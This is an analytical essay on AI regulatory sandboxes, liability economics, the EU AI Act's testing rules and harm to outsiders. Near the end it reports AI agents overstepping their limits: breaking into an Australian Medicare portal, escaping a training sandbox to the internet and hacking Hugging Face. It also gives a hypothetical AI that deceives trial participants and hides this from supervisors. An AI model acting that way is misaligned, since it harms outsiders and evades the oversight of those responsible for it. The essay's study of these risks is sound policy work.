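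The same leadership was also dropping lawsuits and ending companies' obligations under earlier settlements, as Bieker, Kim and Groh (2025) describe in *Regulatory Rollback And Lingering Limbo*. Companies therefore had less to fear from the CFPB even without a letter, and did not have to send it data or accept limits on a trial in return. However, Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) advised clients that state enforcement and private lawsuits would continue.

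Arizona opened the first state financial sandbox in 2018, and it relied more on numerical limits than the federal programmes did. A company could normally test a product without the usual state licence for up to two years, on no more than 10,000 consumers. The law also capped the size of loans and money transfers. Companies had to tell customers that taking part in the sandbox did not make the company immune from civil liability.

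### What the studies measured

In the UK sandbox's first round, 75% of the accepted companies completed their tests, and around 90% of those continued towards a wider launch. By April 2019, 47 companies had completed tests. About two years after the first round, 76% of its participants were still active, compared with 57% of the applicants the FCA rejected.

This comparison can't show that the sandbox helped companies survive. The FCA had picked the applicants it considered most innovative and most ready to test, and those companies might have done better anyway. That round also had only 24 participants and 45 rejected applicants. In groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. The FCA itself wrote that a causal link was very difficult to establish.

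*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) compares changes in funding at companies that had just entered the UK sandbox with changes at companies that had not, which was possible because companies entered in rounds. After entry, companies raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. This is much better evidence than the FCA's survival figures, although the timing of entry was not random, since a company might apply just as its product becomes attractive to investors.

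*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) studied the same programme and found some evidence that its benefits spread beyond the participants. The World Bank's 2020 survey covered more countries in less depth, counting 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries. It drew mainly on regulators' experience of designing and running sandboxes, so it could not show whether customers were better or worse off.

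A lender that tricked its customers into expensive loans could still attract investors, survive for years and patent its software, and so score well on all the main outcomes in these studies. To find out whether a sandbox caused harm, researchers would need to follow the customers and compare their losses and complaints with those of similar people who used ordinary products. They would also need to follow people like Upstart's rejected applicants, who would not appear in any count of customers' losses because they never became borrowers.

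A few trials did measure what happened to customers. HSBC, a large bank, worked with a start-up called Pariti to test an app that used automatic rules to help people save. Users saved around 20% more than similar customers outside the trial. This is useful evidence about one savings app, but it is of little use for judging the risks of other products.

Allen, a law professor at American University, reviewed the first ten years of sandboxes in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) and concluded that they appear to help the technology companies that take part. Allen found no evidence on whether anyone else benefits from the resulting products, or on how sandboxes affect regulation more broadly. The article warns against rushing to adopt AI sandboxes that roll back legal protections. The UK evidence can't show whether such rollbacks are safe, because the FCA seems to have rolled back so little. The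 higher funding may have come mainly from the guidance and the reassurance that a regulator had looked at the company.

### Can small trials endanger the financial system?

Allen (2019) raised a different objection in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, arguing that these programmes neglect financial stability because regulators judge each trial alone. This is systemic risk in the financial sense, which differs from the AI Act's use of the term.

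Suppose ten companies each test an automated investment adviser on 500 clients. The regulator checks every trial for bad advice and finds none. All ten companies then get full licences and grow to 500,000 clients each. Their models learned from similar data, so when share prices fall, they all advise clients to sell the same shares. Five million people try to sell at once, and prices collapse. None of the ten trials would have revealed this danger, because it came from all the advisers giving the same advice at the same time.

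Supporters of sandboxes can reply that the trials themselves involved only 5,000 people, far too few to move the stock market. The FCA's 2015 proposal required companies to keep tests small enough not to endanger the financial system. Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, describe limits on time and customers as part of the definition of a sandbox, and list fast learning and early correction among its advantages. A company must also persuade the FCA to lift its restrictions before it can grow, which gives regulators another chance to assess the wider risk.

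The reply is convincing for the trials but not for what follows them. Simultaneous selling becomes dangerous only at a large scale, so a test on 500 clients provides no evidence about that danger. Yet a successful test helps a company attract investors and win a full licence, as most first-year participants with restricted licences did. Regulators could easily mistake this success for evidence about a risk that the trial never tested. As a partial remedy, they could ask each company leaving the sandbox which models and data it relies on, and compare the answers across all participants.

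AI sandboxes face the same problem if many products run on the same few general-purpose models. An AI assistant in a Spanish hospital and an AI benefits adviser in Finland could share a flaw that looks minor in each trial.

### What would a frontier model trial keep?

The table compares a test of digital-currency transfers with a test of the cyber model from the Utah example, which 200 companies would use to check their defences.

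| Safeguard | Money-transfer trial | Cyber model trial |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on customers | Limits how many people can lose money | Limits users, but not the people whom one user could harm |
| Losses in money | The company can refund them | It can repay stolen money, but not undo deaths or recall leaked records |
| Known customers | The company can warn and repay everyone affected | It knows its users, but the victims may be strangers |
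| Money set aside | The regulator can calculate the largest bill | Nobody can calculate a reliable maximum |
| Power to stop | Prevents further transfers | Cuts off users, but not someone with a stolen copy |

The most the money-transfer company could owe its customers is easy to calculate. If 200 customers can each have at most £500 in transit, the company can lose no more than £100,000 of their money at once. The FCA can ask for that sum in advance, so the customers are protected even if the whole system fails. A similar calculation doesn't work for the cyber model, because the damage from one user attacking a hospital network depends very little on how many users there are or what each one pays or stores. A developer could set aside $1 billion, which would help, but the regulator would not know whether it was enough.

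The sandbox record also involves companies very different from frontier AI developers. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* reports that 87% of the firms that applied to the sandbox or a related advice service in 2025 were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. AI featured in 31% of the applications. Compared with a small company that uses AI to assess loans, a developer that trains a frontier model could pay far more compensation but could also do far more damage, and its staff would probably understand the model much better than the regulator's staff would.

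There have also been few trials. The FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026) implies that the regulator had accepted a little over 200 applications by March 2026. Even if 200 trials had all ended without a serious accident, the true rate of serious accidents could be as high as 1.5% per trial, by the rule of thumb used for Utah's prescription pilot. A regulator could accept that rate when an accident means refunding £100,000, but not when it could mean a $20 billion cyberattack.

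Developers could test their systems without outside users. In 2015, the FCA proposed a "virtual sandbox" in which companies would test products on existing data without entering the real market, and it concluded that this carried no risk to customers or financial stability. That assumption is reasonable for software that calculates insurance premiums, but unsafe for a model that can break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models did before they hacked Hugging Face. Testing such a model in isolation requires security strong enough to contain it, which the regulator would have to check before the test began.

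One of the FCA's safeguards might transfer better. In a test of automated financial advice, customers received a report from the software but were told not to act on it until a qualified adviser had confirmed it. The developer of the cyber model could likewise require a person's approval before the model touched any outside system. This would prevent many accidents, provided that the reviewers understood what they were approving and the model could not act without their approval. But waiting for approval would make the model much slower, and companies might want it mainly because it can find and fix a flaw faster than a person can read about it.

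## Do companies still take enough care if fines are lifted but damages remain?

Damages alone can make a company careful if it could pay for the harm and its victims would probably sue. Damages deter much less when the harm is many times larger than the company's assets, because it can't lose more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it largely determines how much deterrence a sandbox loses by lifting fines.

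### What rules and lawsuits each do well

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with safety regulation on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Companies often know more about their own products than a regulator does, which favours liability. A regulator may have to write one rule for many companies, while under liability each company can match its precautions to the damages it expects to pay. Liability also leads to court costs only when someone is hurt. But a rule can bind a company that has few assets or whose victims never find out who harmed them.

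*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows how these considerations trade off in a numerical example. Each company could cause an accident costing between $10,000 and $100,000. The regulator knows this range but can't tell the companies apart, so its best single rule requires every company to spend $86.12 on precautions. Liability alone works better than this rule if companies have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, but the rule works better if companies have $60,000 and victims sue half the time.

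For the companies with $80,000, the best policy is to combine liability with a weaker rule that requires only $70 of precautions. Fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies take more precautions than the rule requires. For the companies with $60,000, liability adds nothing to the rule. A sandbox that lifts fines but keeps damages therefore relies on lawsuits to make companies take precautions, even though for some companies only the rule was doing so.

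### A $100 billion harm and a company with $2 billion

Shavell's model is simple enough to apply to a frontier developer. The company chooses how much to spend on precautions, x. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as it spends more. H is the harm an accident would cause, and A is the value of the company's assets. Society is best off when the cost of precautions plus the expected harm is as small as possible:

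x + p(x) · H

The company cares about the cost of precautions plus the damages it expects to pay. If victims always sue and the company must compensate them whether or not it was careless, it minimises:

x + p(x) · min(H, A)

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 liability than a $30,000 one.

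Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets runs a model that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The developer could halve that chance for $30 million a year. This would reduce expected harm from $100 million a year to $50 million, so the precaution is worth much more to society than it costs. But the developer can lose only $2 billion, so its expected damages would fall from $2 million a year to $1 million. It therefore skips the precaution, because it would spend $30 million a year to save $1 million.

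A fine for skipping the precaution would have to make up the missing $29 million. If the regulator catches half of the companies that skip it, the fine must exceed $58 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would add only $500,000 to the expected cost, so waiving that fine would hardly affect the decision. A maximum of 3% of turnover, like the EU's for providers of general-purpose models, would come to $60 million for a developer with a turnover of $2 billion, so waiving it could easily change the developer's decision.

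The model leaves out some reasons for care. A bankrupt company's owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets, and most people who build AI systems don't want to kill anyone. Without a fine, the developer would buy the precaution only if these motives were worth another $29 million a year to it. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists reasons why AI companies may take too little care, including a race for market share and overconfident founders.

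The result also depends on the kind of liability. Under a negligence rule, which applies to most accidents, a company pays only if it was careless. Buying the precaution would then remove the developer's entire $2 million of expected damages instead of half. Shavell showed that this stronger incentive makes the judgment-proof problem less severe. In this example, a developer with $2 billion in assets would still skip the precaution under either rule. It would need more than $30 billion in assets before it bought the precaution under negligence, and more than $60 billion if it had to pay regardless of fault.

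The developer also has to decide whether to run the model at all. Suppose the model earns the developer $40 million a year and benefits nobody else. Even with the precaution, society bears $80 million in costs and expected harm, so the model shouldn't run. But the developer pays only $31 million, including expected damages, and makes a $9 million profit. A fine for skipping the precaution doesn't solve this, because the developer can take the precaution and still profit from running the model. The regulator would have to refuse the trial or charge the developer for the remaining risk.

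### A $10 million harm

Suppose the same developer tests an appointment system for clinics. Each year the system has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, mostly by delaying treatment. A $20,000 software check would halve that chance.

| | Frontier model | Appointment system |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if an accident happens | $100 billion | $10 million |
| Annual chance without the precaution | 0.1% | 1% |
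| Annual cost of the precaution | $30 million | $20,000 |
| Value of the precaution to society | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Damages it saves a developer with $2 billion | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Does the developer buy it without a fine? | No | Yes |
| Fine needed, if the regulator catches half of offenders | More than $58 million | None |

Because the developer can pay the full $10 million in damages, its interests match society's and it buys the check. Lifting the fine therefore does the public almost no harm.

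This assumes that the victims sue, but patients may never learn that software delayed their treatment. Shavell's full formula multiplies expected damages by the chance of a lawsuit. If that chance is one in four, the check saves the developer only $12,500, so the developer skips it. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that courts could correct for this by raising damages, here to four times the harm. A fine of slightly more than $15,000 would also be enough.

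The example also assumes a rich company, but many sandbox participants are start-ups. For a start-up with $1 million in assets, the check would save only $5,000 in expected damages even if every victim sued. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the same problem among thinly funded companies that sell AI legal services. The start-up would buy the check if it faced a fine of a little over $30,000, which it could afford. Even for a small trial, a regulator therefore needs to compare the worst plausible harm with the company's assets and insurance cover before assuming that damages are enough.

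### Precautions that nobody wrote into the plan

Sandboxes often make relief from fines conditional. The EU's exemption, for example, protects a company only while it follows its plan. If the plan requires the $30 million precaution and the fine for skipping it is $60 million, the developer has as much reason to buy it as it would outside the sandbox. It may even have more reason, because the regulator watches sandbox companies closely. If the regulator would catch 90% of lapses instead of half, a fine of just over $32 million would be enough.

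In the third month of the trial, the developer's engineers think of another measure that would cost $10 million and halve the remaining risk. It would be worth $25 million to society but would save the developer only $500,000 in expected damages. Outside the sandbox, the regulator might be able to fine the developer for ignoring a known risk. Inside, the developer is protected as long as it follows the plan, so it has little financial reason to adopt the measure. It may even avoid mentioning the idea in case the regulator adds it to the plan.

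The plan could require the developer to report new dangers and take whatever further steps the regulator specifies. That would help with dangers someone has noticed. Finding the others takes a search, and a plan can require one without ensuring that it is done well. A company that expects to pay damages for every harm it causes has a reason to search well, but only for harms whose damages it could afford.

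Assets limit fines too, since a start-up with $50 million can't pay $58 million. But a fine only has to exceed what a company saves by being careless, which is usually far less than the harm, and a regulator can impose it before anyone is hurt. Shavell argues more generally that liability works well only if a company's assets are close to the harm it might cause, while regulation and taxes on expected harm don't depend on this. After a $100 billion disaster, a fine would achieve very little, because the government would be competing with the victims for the same $2 billion. So the fines most worth keeping are those for skipping precautions.

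If a company is too poor for either fines or damages to matter, the regulator can still stop the test. Managers may also fear prison, unless the relief covers criminal penalties, as the proposed US federal waiver would.

### Developers with hundreds of billions

The largest technology companies are better able to pay large damages. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could almost certainly have paid. Most smaller start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt. Anthropic and OpenAI might have been able to raise the money, depending on how their investors reacted.

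A company with $300 billion is well above the $60 billion threshold, so it would buy the $30 million precaution to avoid damages. But it could still be judgment-proof for a larger disaster. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and notes that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus. Suppose a $500 million precaution would halve a 0.01% annual chance of a $16 trillion pandemic. The precaution would be worth $800 million to society but would save the company only $15 million in expected damages. The article proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for whatever one of them can't pay, which would also give them a reason to monitor each other.

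A rich company may also be able to run a trial through a subsidiary that owns very little. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the parent company to guarantee the subsidiary's debts before the trial begins.

Shavell's other remedies include compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements. Shavell (2005) examines both in detail in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*. An asset requirement can shut out companies that should be allowed to operate. In an example from the 1986 article, a chemical plant could cause millions of dollars of damage, but accidents are so unlikely that the expected harm is about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude owners who are willing to pay $100,000 to cover that risk. For the frontier model, a $60 billion requirement would exclude almost every company in the world.

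The government could also promise to pay victims whatever the developer can't. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that few scholars favour compensation schemes funded entirely by the state, except where governments are deeply involved in creating the risk, and it gives sandboxes as an example. A government promise would be much better for the victims, but it wouldn't make the developer any more careful, because the developer would still lose at most $2 billion.

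### Paying for the disaster that almost happened

Ball observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, is already the default way of governing frontier AI in the United States. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters nobody could pay for. Weil wants to strengthen tort law so that it works even for these disasters.

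Weil's solution is punitive damages. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add the expected cost of the catastrophe to the victims' compensation.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

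The proposal could work on the developer with $2 billion, whose model causes $100 million of expected harm a year. If the model causes a smaller accident that reveals the danger about once every ten years, the court would have to award $1 billion each time for the developer to expect to pay $100 million a year, which it could afford. Halving the risk would halve the award and save the developer $50 million a year on average, so it would buy the $30 million precaution.

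But if a revealing accident happens only once a century, the award would have to be $10 billion, or $5 billion with the precaution. Either award would bankrupt the developer, so halving the risk saves it nothing in punitive damages. Weil accepts that the approach works badly if such "warning shots" are unlikely.

Developers might also learn to prevent the warning shots without making a catastrophe any less likely. In the clinical trial example, a developer could block dishonest recruitment messages but leave the system just as likely to deceive people in other ways. In an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledged this danger and said the size of the award should depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is linked to the larger risk. A developer would then gain little from preventing only the smaller harm, provided that courts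 could tell how closely the two were linked.

### Could courts make this work?

Current American law would block most such awards. Courts generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which Weil concedes would be hard to prove in most AI cases. The punitive award in the clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but they couldn't override the constitutional limit.

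Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects these estimates to be erratic and suspects that developers would see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risks, at least implicitly, and do so earlier, whereas a jury has seen how the system failed. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), he adds that juries' estimates can be inaccurate as long as they aren't systematically too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

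Weil is right that regulators have the same problem, but errors don't average out when a company can go bankrupt. Suppose the correct award is $2 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $200 million or $3.8 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $2 billion would pay either $200 million or $2 billion, an average of $1.1 billion.

Trout would instead make developers pay the government a fee each time they train a large model, with the amount based on a survey of experts' risk estimates. In the worked example, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million a year, or $50 million with the precaution. The developer could afford either amount, and spending $30 million on the precaution would lower its fee by $50 million. The fee doesn't require a warning shot, but experts would have to give honest and reasonably accurate answers about events that have never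 happened. Trout proposes paying them in a way that rewards honesty, but acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Causation is a problem for liability of any kind, because a victim has to show that a particular company caused the harm, and several companies may have contributed to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if the law leaves any of them without liability, that company will invest too little in prevention. Some contributions are also too remote for liability. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a powerful model, which helps its competitors catch up and pushes another developer into releasing a dangerous system too early. If that system causes an accident, no court would plausibly hold the first company liable, even though it contributed.

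Negligence also depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen and done. Under the Learned Hand formula, an American test, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The developer that skips the $30 million precaution clearly fails this test, but only if the court knows that the chance of disaster was 0.1%. *Unsettled Law* (2024) points out that it is hard to say which precautions are reasonable for a general-purpose model because it has so many uses. Weil would avoid the question through strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability in American law.

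Critics worry that strict liability would discourage useful research. Weil answers that liability should stop only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise research that benefits the public. This answer works if developers capture most of the benefits of their work or the subsidies reach the right projects. Otherwise, developers that pay for all the harm they cause but keep only part of the benefit will abandon some worthwhile projects.

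Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Many injured people already have health insurance, so they would pay for the same cover twice, through their premiums and through the higher prices that companies charge to pay for their own insurance. This objection is serious for ordinary injuries but weaker for catastrophes, because much of that duplicate cover doesn't exist. Trout reports that policies almost always exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

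Courts are also slow, and an appeal over an accident could easily take longer than a sandbox trial, which may last a year or two. Weil replies that legislatures can set the rules in advance and that developers will respond to the damages they expect before any court has ruled. So far, California has not taken that approach. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that SB 53 does not focus on liability for harm, unlike an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

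Weil's proposal could be used to defend lifting fines, because Weil argues that developers who expect to pay for the risks they create would probably adopt clearly worthwhile safety measures without being told to. But that argument depends on a form of liability that American developers don't yet face. Under an ordinary negligence rule, a developer with $2 billion that skips the $30 million precaution still expects to save $28 million a year.

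## Can relief be justified when harm is irreversible or falls on people outside the trial?

The volunteers in the mole trial agreed to its risks, but people who have never heard of a trial cannot agree to it or refuse.

Even small trials involve people outside them. Suppose 200 volunteers test an AI assistant that reads and answers their email. If each has 300 contacts, the assistant could handle messages from up to 60,000 people who never agreed to take part. If it forwards a friend's medical news to a volunteer's whole address book, that harms the friend.

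A trial's mistakes can also affect people who refuse to take part. Suppose a hospital tests an agent that ranks emergency patients, and one patient declines, so the patient's data is kept out of the test and a nurse ranks that patient by hand. The agent wrongly moves six others ahead in the same queue, and the patient who declined waits two more hours.

Communities sometimes vote when it is impractical to ask everyone individually for consent. In 2016, before a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes in the Florida Keys, voters across the county approved the idea, but those in the neighbourhood first proposed for the release rejected it. The company later released the mosquitoes elsewhere in the Keys. A vote was possible because people knew roughly how far the mosquitoes would fly, and therefore who might be affected. It would be much harder to decide who should vote on testing an AI model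 that could break into computers anywhere.

### Which conditions apply inside a sandbox?

Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets conditions for testing high-risk AI systems in the real world. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current text. A company must send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which checks that products follow the rules. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. Qualified people must oversee the test, and participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

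Two other conditions are that participants have given informed consent and that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions can be "effectively reversed and disregarded".

Only a "subject" has to consent, and the Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, so the volunteer's friend is not one. Under Article 61, subjects must be told the purpose and length of the test, their right to refuse, how to ask for a decision to be reversed, and any "possible inconvenience". The list does not mention injury, but the Act's definition of informed consent covers everything relevant to the decision to take part, which surely includes the risk of injury.

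The Act allows a law enforcement test to go ahead without consent if seeking it would make the test impossible, but neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the subjects. It has no similar rule for people outside the trial. Such a rule would forbid companies from harming anyone whose consent they can't seek, which is strict but easy to understand.

Article 60 may not apply in a sandbox, because its title refers to testing "outside AI regulatory sandboxes". Article 58(4), which covers tests inside sandboxes, requires the authority and the company to agree on appropriate safeguards but does not mention consent or reversibility. A company could also argue that meeting the conditions in either Article 57 or Article 60 is enough, because the Act's definition of real-world testing refers to the conditions in "Article 57 or 60".

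Article 76(2) largely settles the question. It requires authorities to verify compliance with Article 60 when they supervise real-world tests in a sandbox, and lets them relax only two of its conditions. The amended Article 57(5) supports this answer by requiring the sandbox plan to incorporate any real-world testing plan. The table compares the rules for high-risk systems. Its last column covers the new Article 60a, which lets countries allow road tests and similar trials of products such as cars and aircraft.

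| Condition | Outside a sandbox | Inside a sandbox | Cars, aircraft and similar products outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' informed consent | Required | Required | Required |
| Outputs that people can reverse and disregard | Required | Required | Not on the list |
| Six months at most, with one six-month extension | Required | Authority may relax it | Required |
| Protection of participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability | Required | Authority may relax it | Required |

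An authority can relax the protection of vulnerable participants in a sandbox, which is odd because they may be the people least able to judge what they are agreeing to. The authority must still agree on other safeguards for health and safety, so it could restore the protection in the plan.

The gap in the last column is easier to explain. A strict reversibility rule would probably end road tests, because nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake too late. But road tests also clearly put outsiders at risk, since a cyclist in front of the car can't consent to the test as a passenger can. Article 60a requires a high level of protection for health and safety, but leaves each country that allows such tests to decide how this applies to the cyclist.

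The rules also leave a gap for systems that are not high-risk. Article 76(2) refers to "AI systems" in general, but Article 60 was written for high-risk ones. An ordinary email assistant is probably not high-risk, so its maker could argue that the consent and reversibility requirements do not apply. The authority could avoid this dispute by writing both requirements into the sandbox plan.

### When other people act on the output

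The mole app could meet the reversibility condition, because a wrong answer does little damage in the two days before a dermatologist checks it. The condition is harder to meet when people act on an output immediately or pass it on.

Suppose a hospital tests a model that drafts treatment instructions. A doctor accepts a draft with the wrong dose and sends it to 40 clinics, which use it for a week. The company can withdraw the instructions, and any clinic could have ignored them. But nobody can undo the treatment patients have already received, and the clinics may not know that a model wrote the instructions.

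On a loose reading, this test meets the condition because a doctor was free to reject the draft. On a stricter reading, the hospital must also be able to find everyone who received the draft and correct the mistake before it does lasting harm. The stricter reading fits the word "effectively" better and gives outsiders some protection even though they are not subjects.

An AI agent may act on its output before anyone can review it. If a hospital's agent deletes a file, the hospital can restore it from a backup, but if the agent publishes a patient's records, the hospital can't undo the disclosure once people have read them. A sandbox plan could let an agent take reversible actions alone and require a person's approval for irreversible ones. It could also require the company to record who receives each output, and limit any cure period to mistakes that the company can still undo.

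### What is a year of waiting worth?

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained in 1974 why irreversible steps deserve extra caution. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considers whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain. If people preserve the area now, they can still develop it later, but they can't undo development. Preserving it therefore has extra value because people can decide after learning more. Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* reaches a similar result, and neither argument assumes that people dislike risk.

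Suppose a new AI product has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it earns €10 million a year for two years. If it is dangerous, the loss is €30 million when the company can stop it and €300 million when nobody can. The company can launch now, or wait a year, find out whether the product is dangerous, and launch for the second year only if it is safe.

| | Danger can be stopped | Danger cannot be stopped |
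|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15 | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −12 |
| Wait a year and learn | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

Waiting is worth €9 million in both cases, because the company never launches the dangerous version. The company should launch now if it can stop the product, since waiting would forgo €6 million, and otherwise it should wait.

Between these two cases, waiting can be best even though launching looks worthwhile. With a loss of €120 million, launching now is worth €6 million on average, but waiting is worth €3 million more. A regulator that checks only whether the benefits outweigh the risks would still approve the launch. Utah's third test for a mitigation agreement is roughly this comparison, and it does not cover whether the company could learn more first.

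The example assumes that waiting reveals the danger. If the company learns nothing during the year, it faces the same risk with half the earnings left. In the unstoppable case, launching then would be worth −€21 million, so never launching would be better. If the year's tests catch eight out of ten dangerous products, waiting is worth €3 million. If they catch fewer than seven out of ten, the company should abandon the product.

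The company may also prefer to launch when society would be better off waiting. Suppose it has only €30 million to lose, so victims bear the other €270 million of any loss. Launching the unstoppable product is then worth €15 million to the company, while waiting is still worth €9 million. A fine of €7 million that was certain to be imposed for launching early would make waiting the better choice. If a sandbox forgave that fine, or waived the rule that required the tests, the company would launch. This relief is much harder to defend than relief from a paperwork rule, because it removes the company's reason to wait.

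### Two OpenAI runs that reached outsiders

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show that outsiders can be at risk well before a product reaches customers. On 19 June, an internal agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister released to parliament.

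The outsider was Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems might have been affected, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had disclosed the breach late.

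OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address for tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email the next day.

The second incident affected outsiders less. On 20 September, a research model was training on a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to access the live internet. It found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as explaining that its safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe, had assumed the model could not get online. The article reports no injury or damage to the chatbot service.

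OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would limit the damage from a run that someone is watching, but it would not have helped Services Australia in June, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. In the worked example, a danger that goes unnoticed for weeks belongs in the column for dangers that nobody can stop.

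Both incidents show that a test can reach people who have no connection with it, a risk that most sandbox rules barely address. They aren't evidence that sandbox relief makes companies careless, because both happened in OpenAI's own training or testing and neither account mentions a regulatory sandbox.

Article 60 probably would not have covered similar runs in the EU. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, partly to check whether it complies with the Act. A training run serves a different purpose, and the Act excludes most research and development before a product reaches the market. Even if Article 60 had applied, a breach with no personal data and no lasting damage might not count as a "serious incident", so the company might not have had to report it. If it did, it would have reported to the authority, and Article 60 would not have required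 it to tell the outsider.

Before these two incidents, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed evaluations in which models accessed real organisations.

A test of a frontier model can be more dangerous than its launch, although sandboxes are based on the idea that a test is a smaller, safer version of a launch. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models in that evaluation ran without the type of safeguards OpenAI uses for its public models. They behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. A short, easy test might therefore have missed the danger, but a test demanding enough to reveal it was also more likely to affect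 outsiders.

### Patients who die waiting

People can also die because of a delay. If the figures in the example counted lives instead of millions of euros, a safe product would save ten people a year, and waiting a year would lead to nine deaths on average. Launching now would lead to only three on average if the company could stop a dangerous product, so waiting would lead to six more deaths. Neither the patients who die for lack of the product nor the bystanders exposed to its launch consented to the decision that affected them.

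This is a strong argument for letting stoppable products start early, and it could justify waiving a rule that delays them. It doesn't justify launching the unstoppable product, which would kill 30 people on average to save the nine. Many people would also see a moral difference between failing to save a patient and killing a stranger, and most legal systems treat the two differently. That makes the case for waiting somewhat stronger than it would be if we only compared the number of deaths.

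The numbers also depend on what care the patients would otherwise have. A year's delay may cause very few deaths if a doctor can do the same job a little more slowly, but many if the patients have no doctor, as the Utah office feared was true of some people who need repeat prescriptions.

### Learner drivers and falling aircraft

Learner drivers use public roads without the consent of the pedestrians they put at risk. Requiring every pedestrian's consent would effectively ban driving, since drivers have to learn somewhere. Similarly, a rule that no trial may ever put an outsider at any risk would ban a supervised delivery robot because it might knock a mirror off a parked car.

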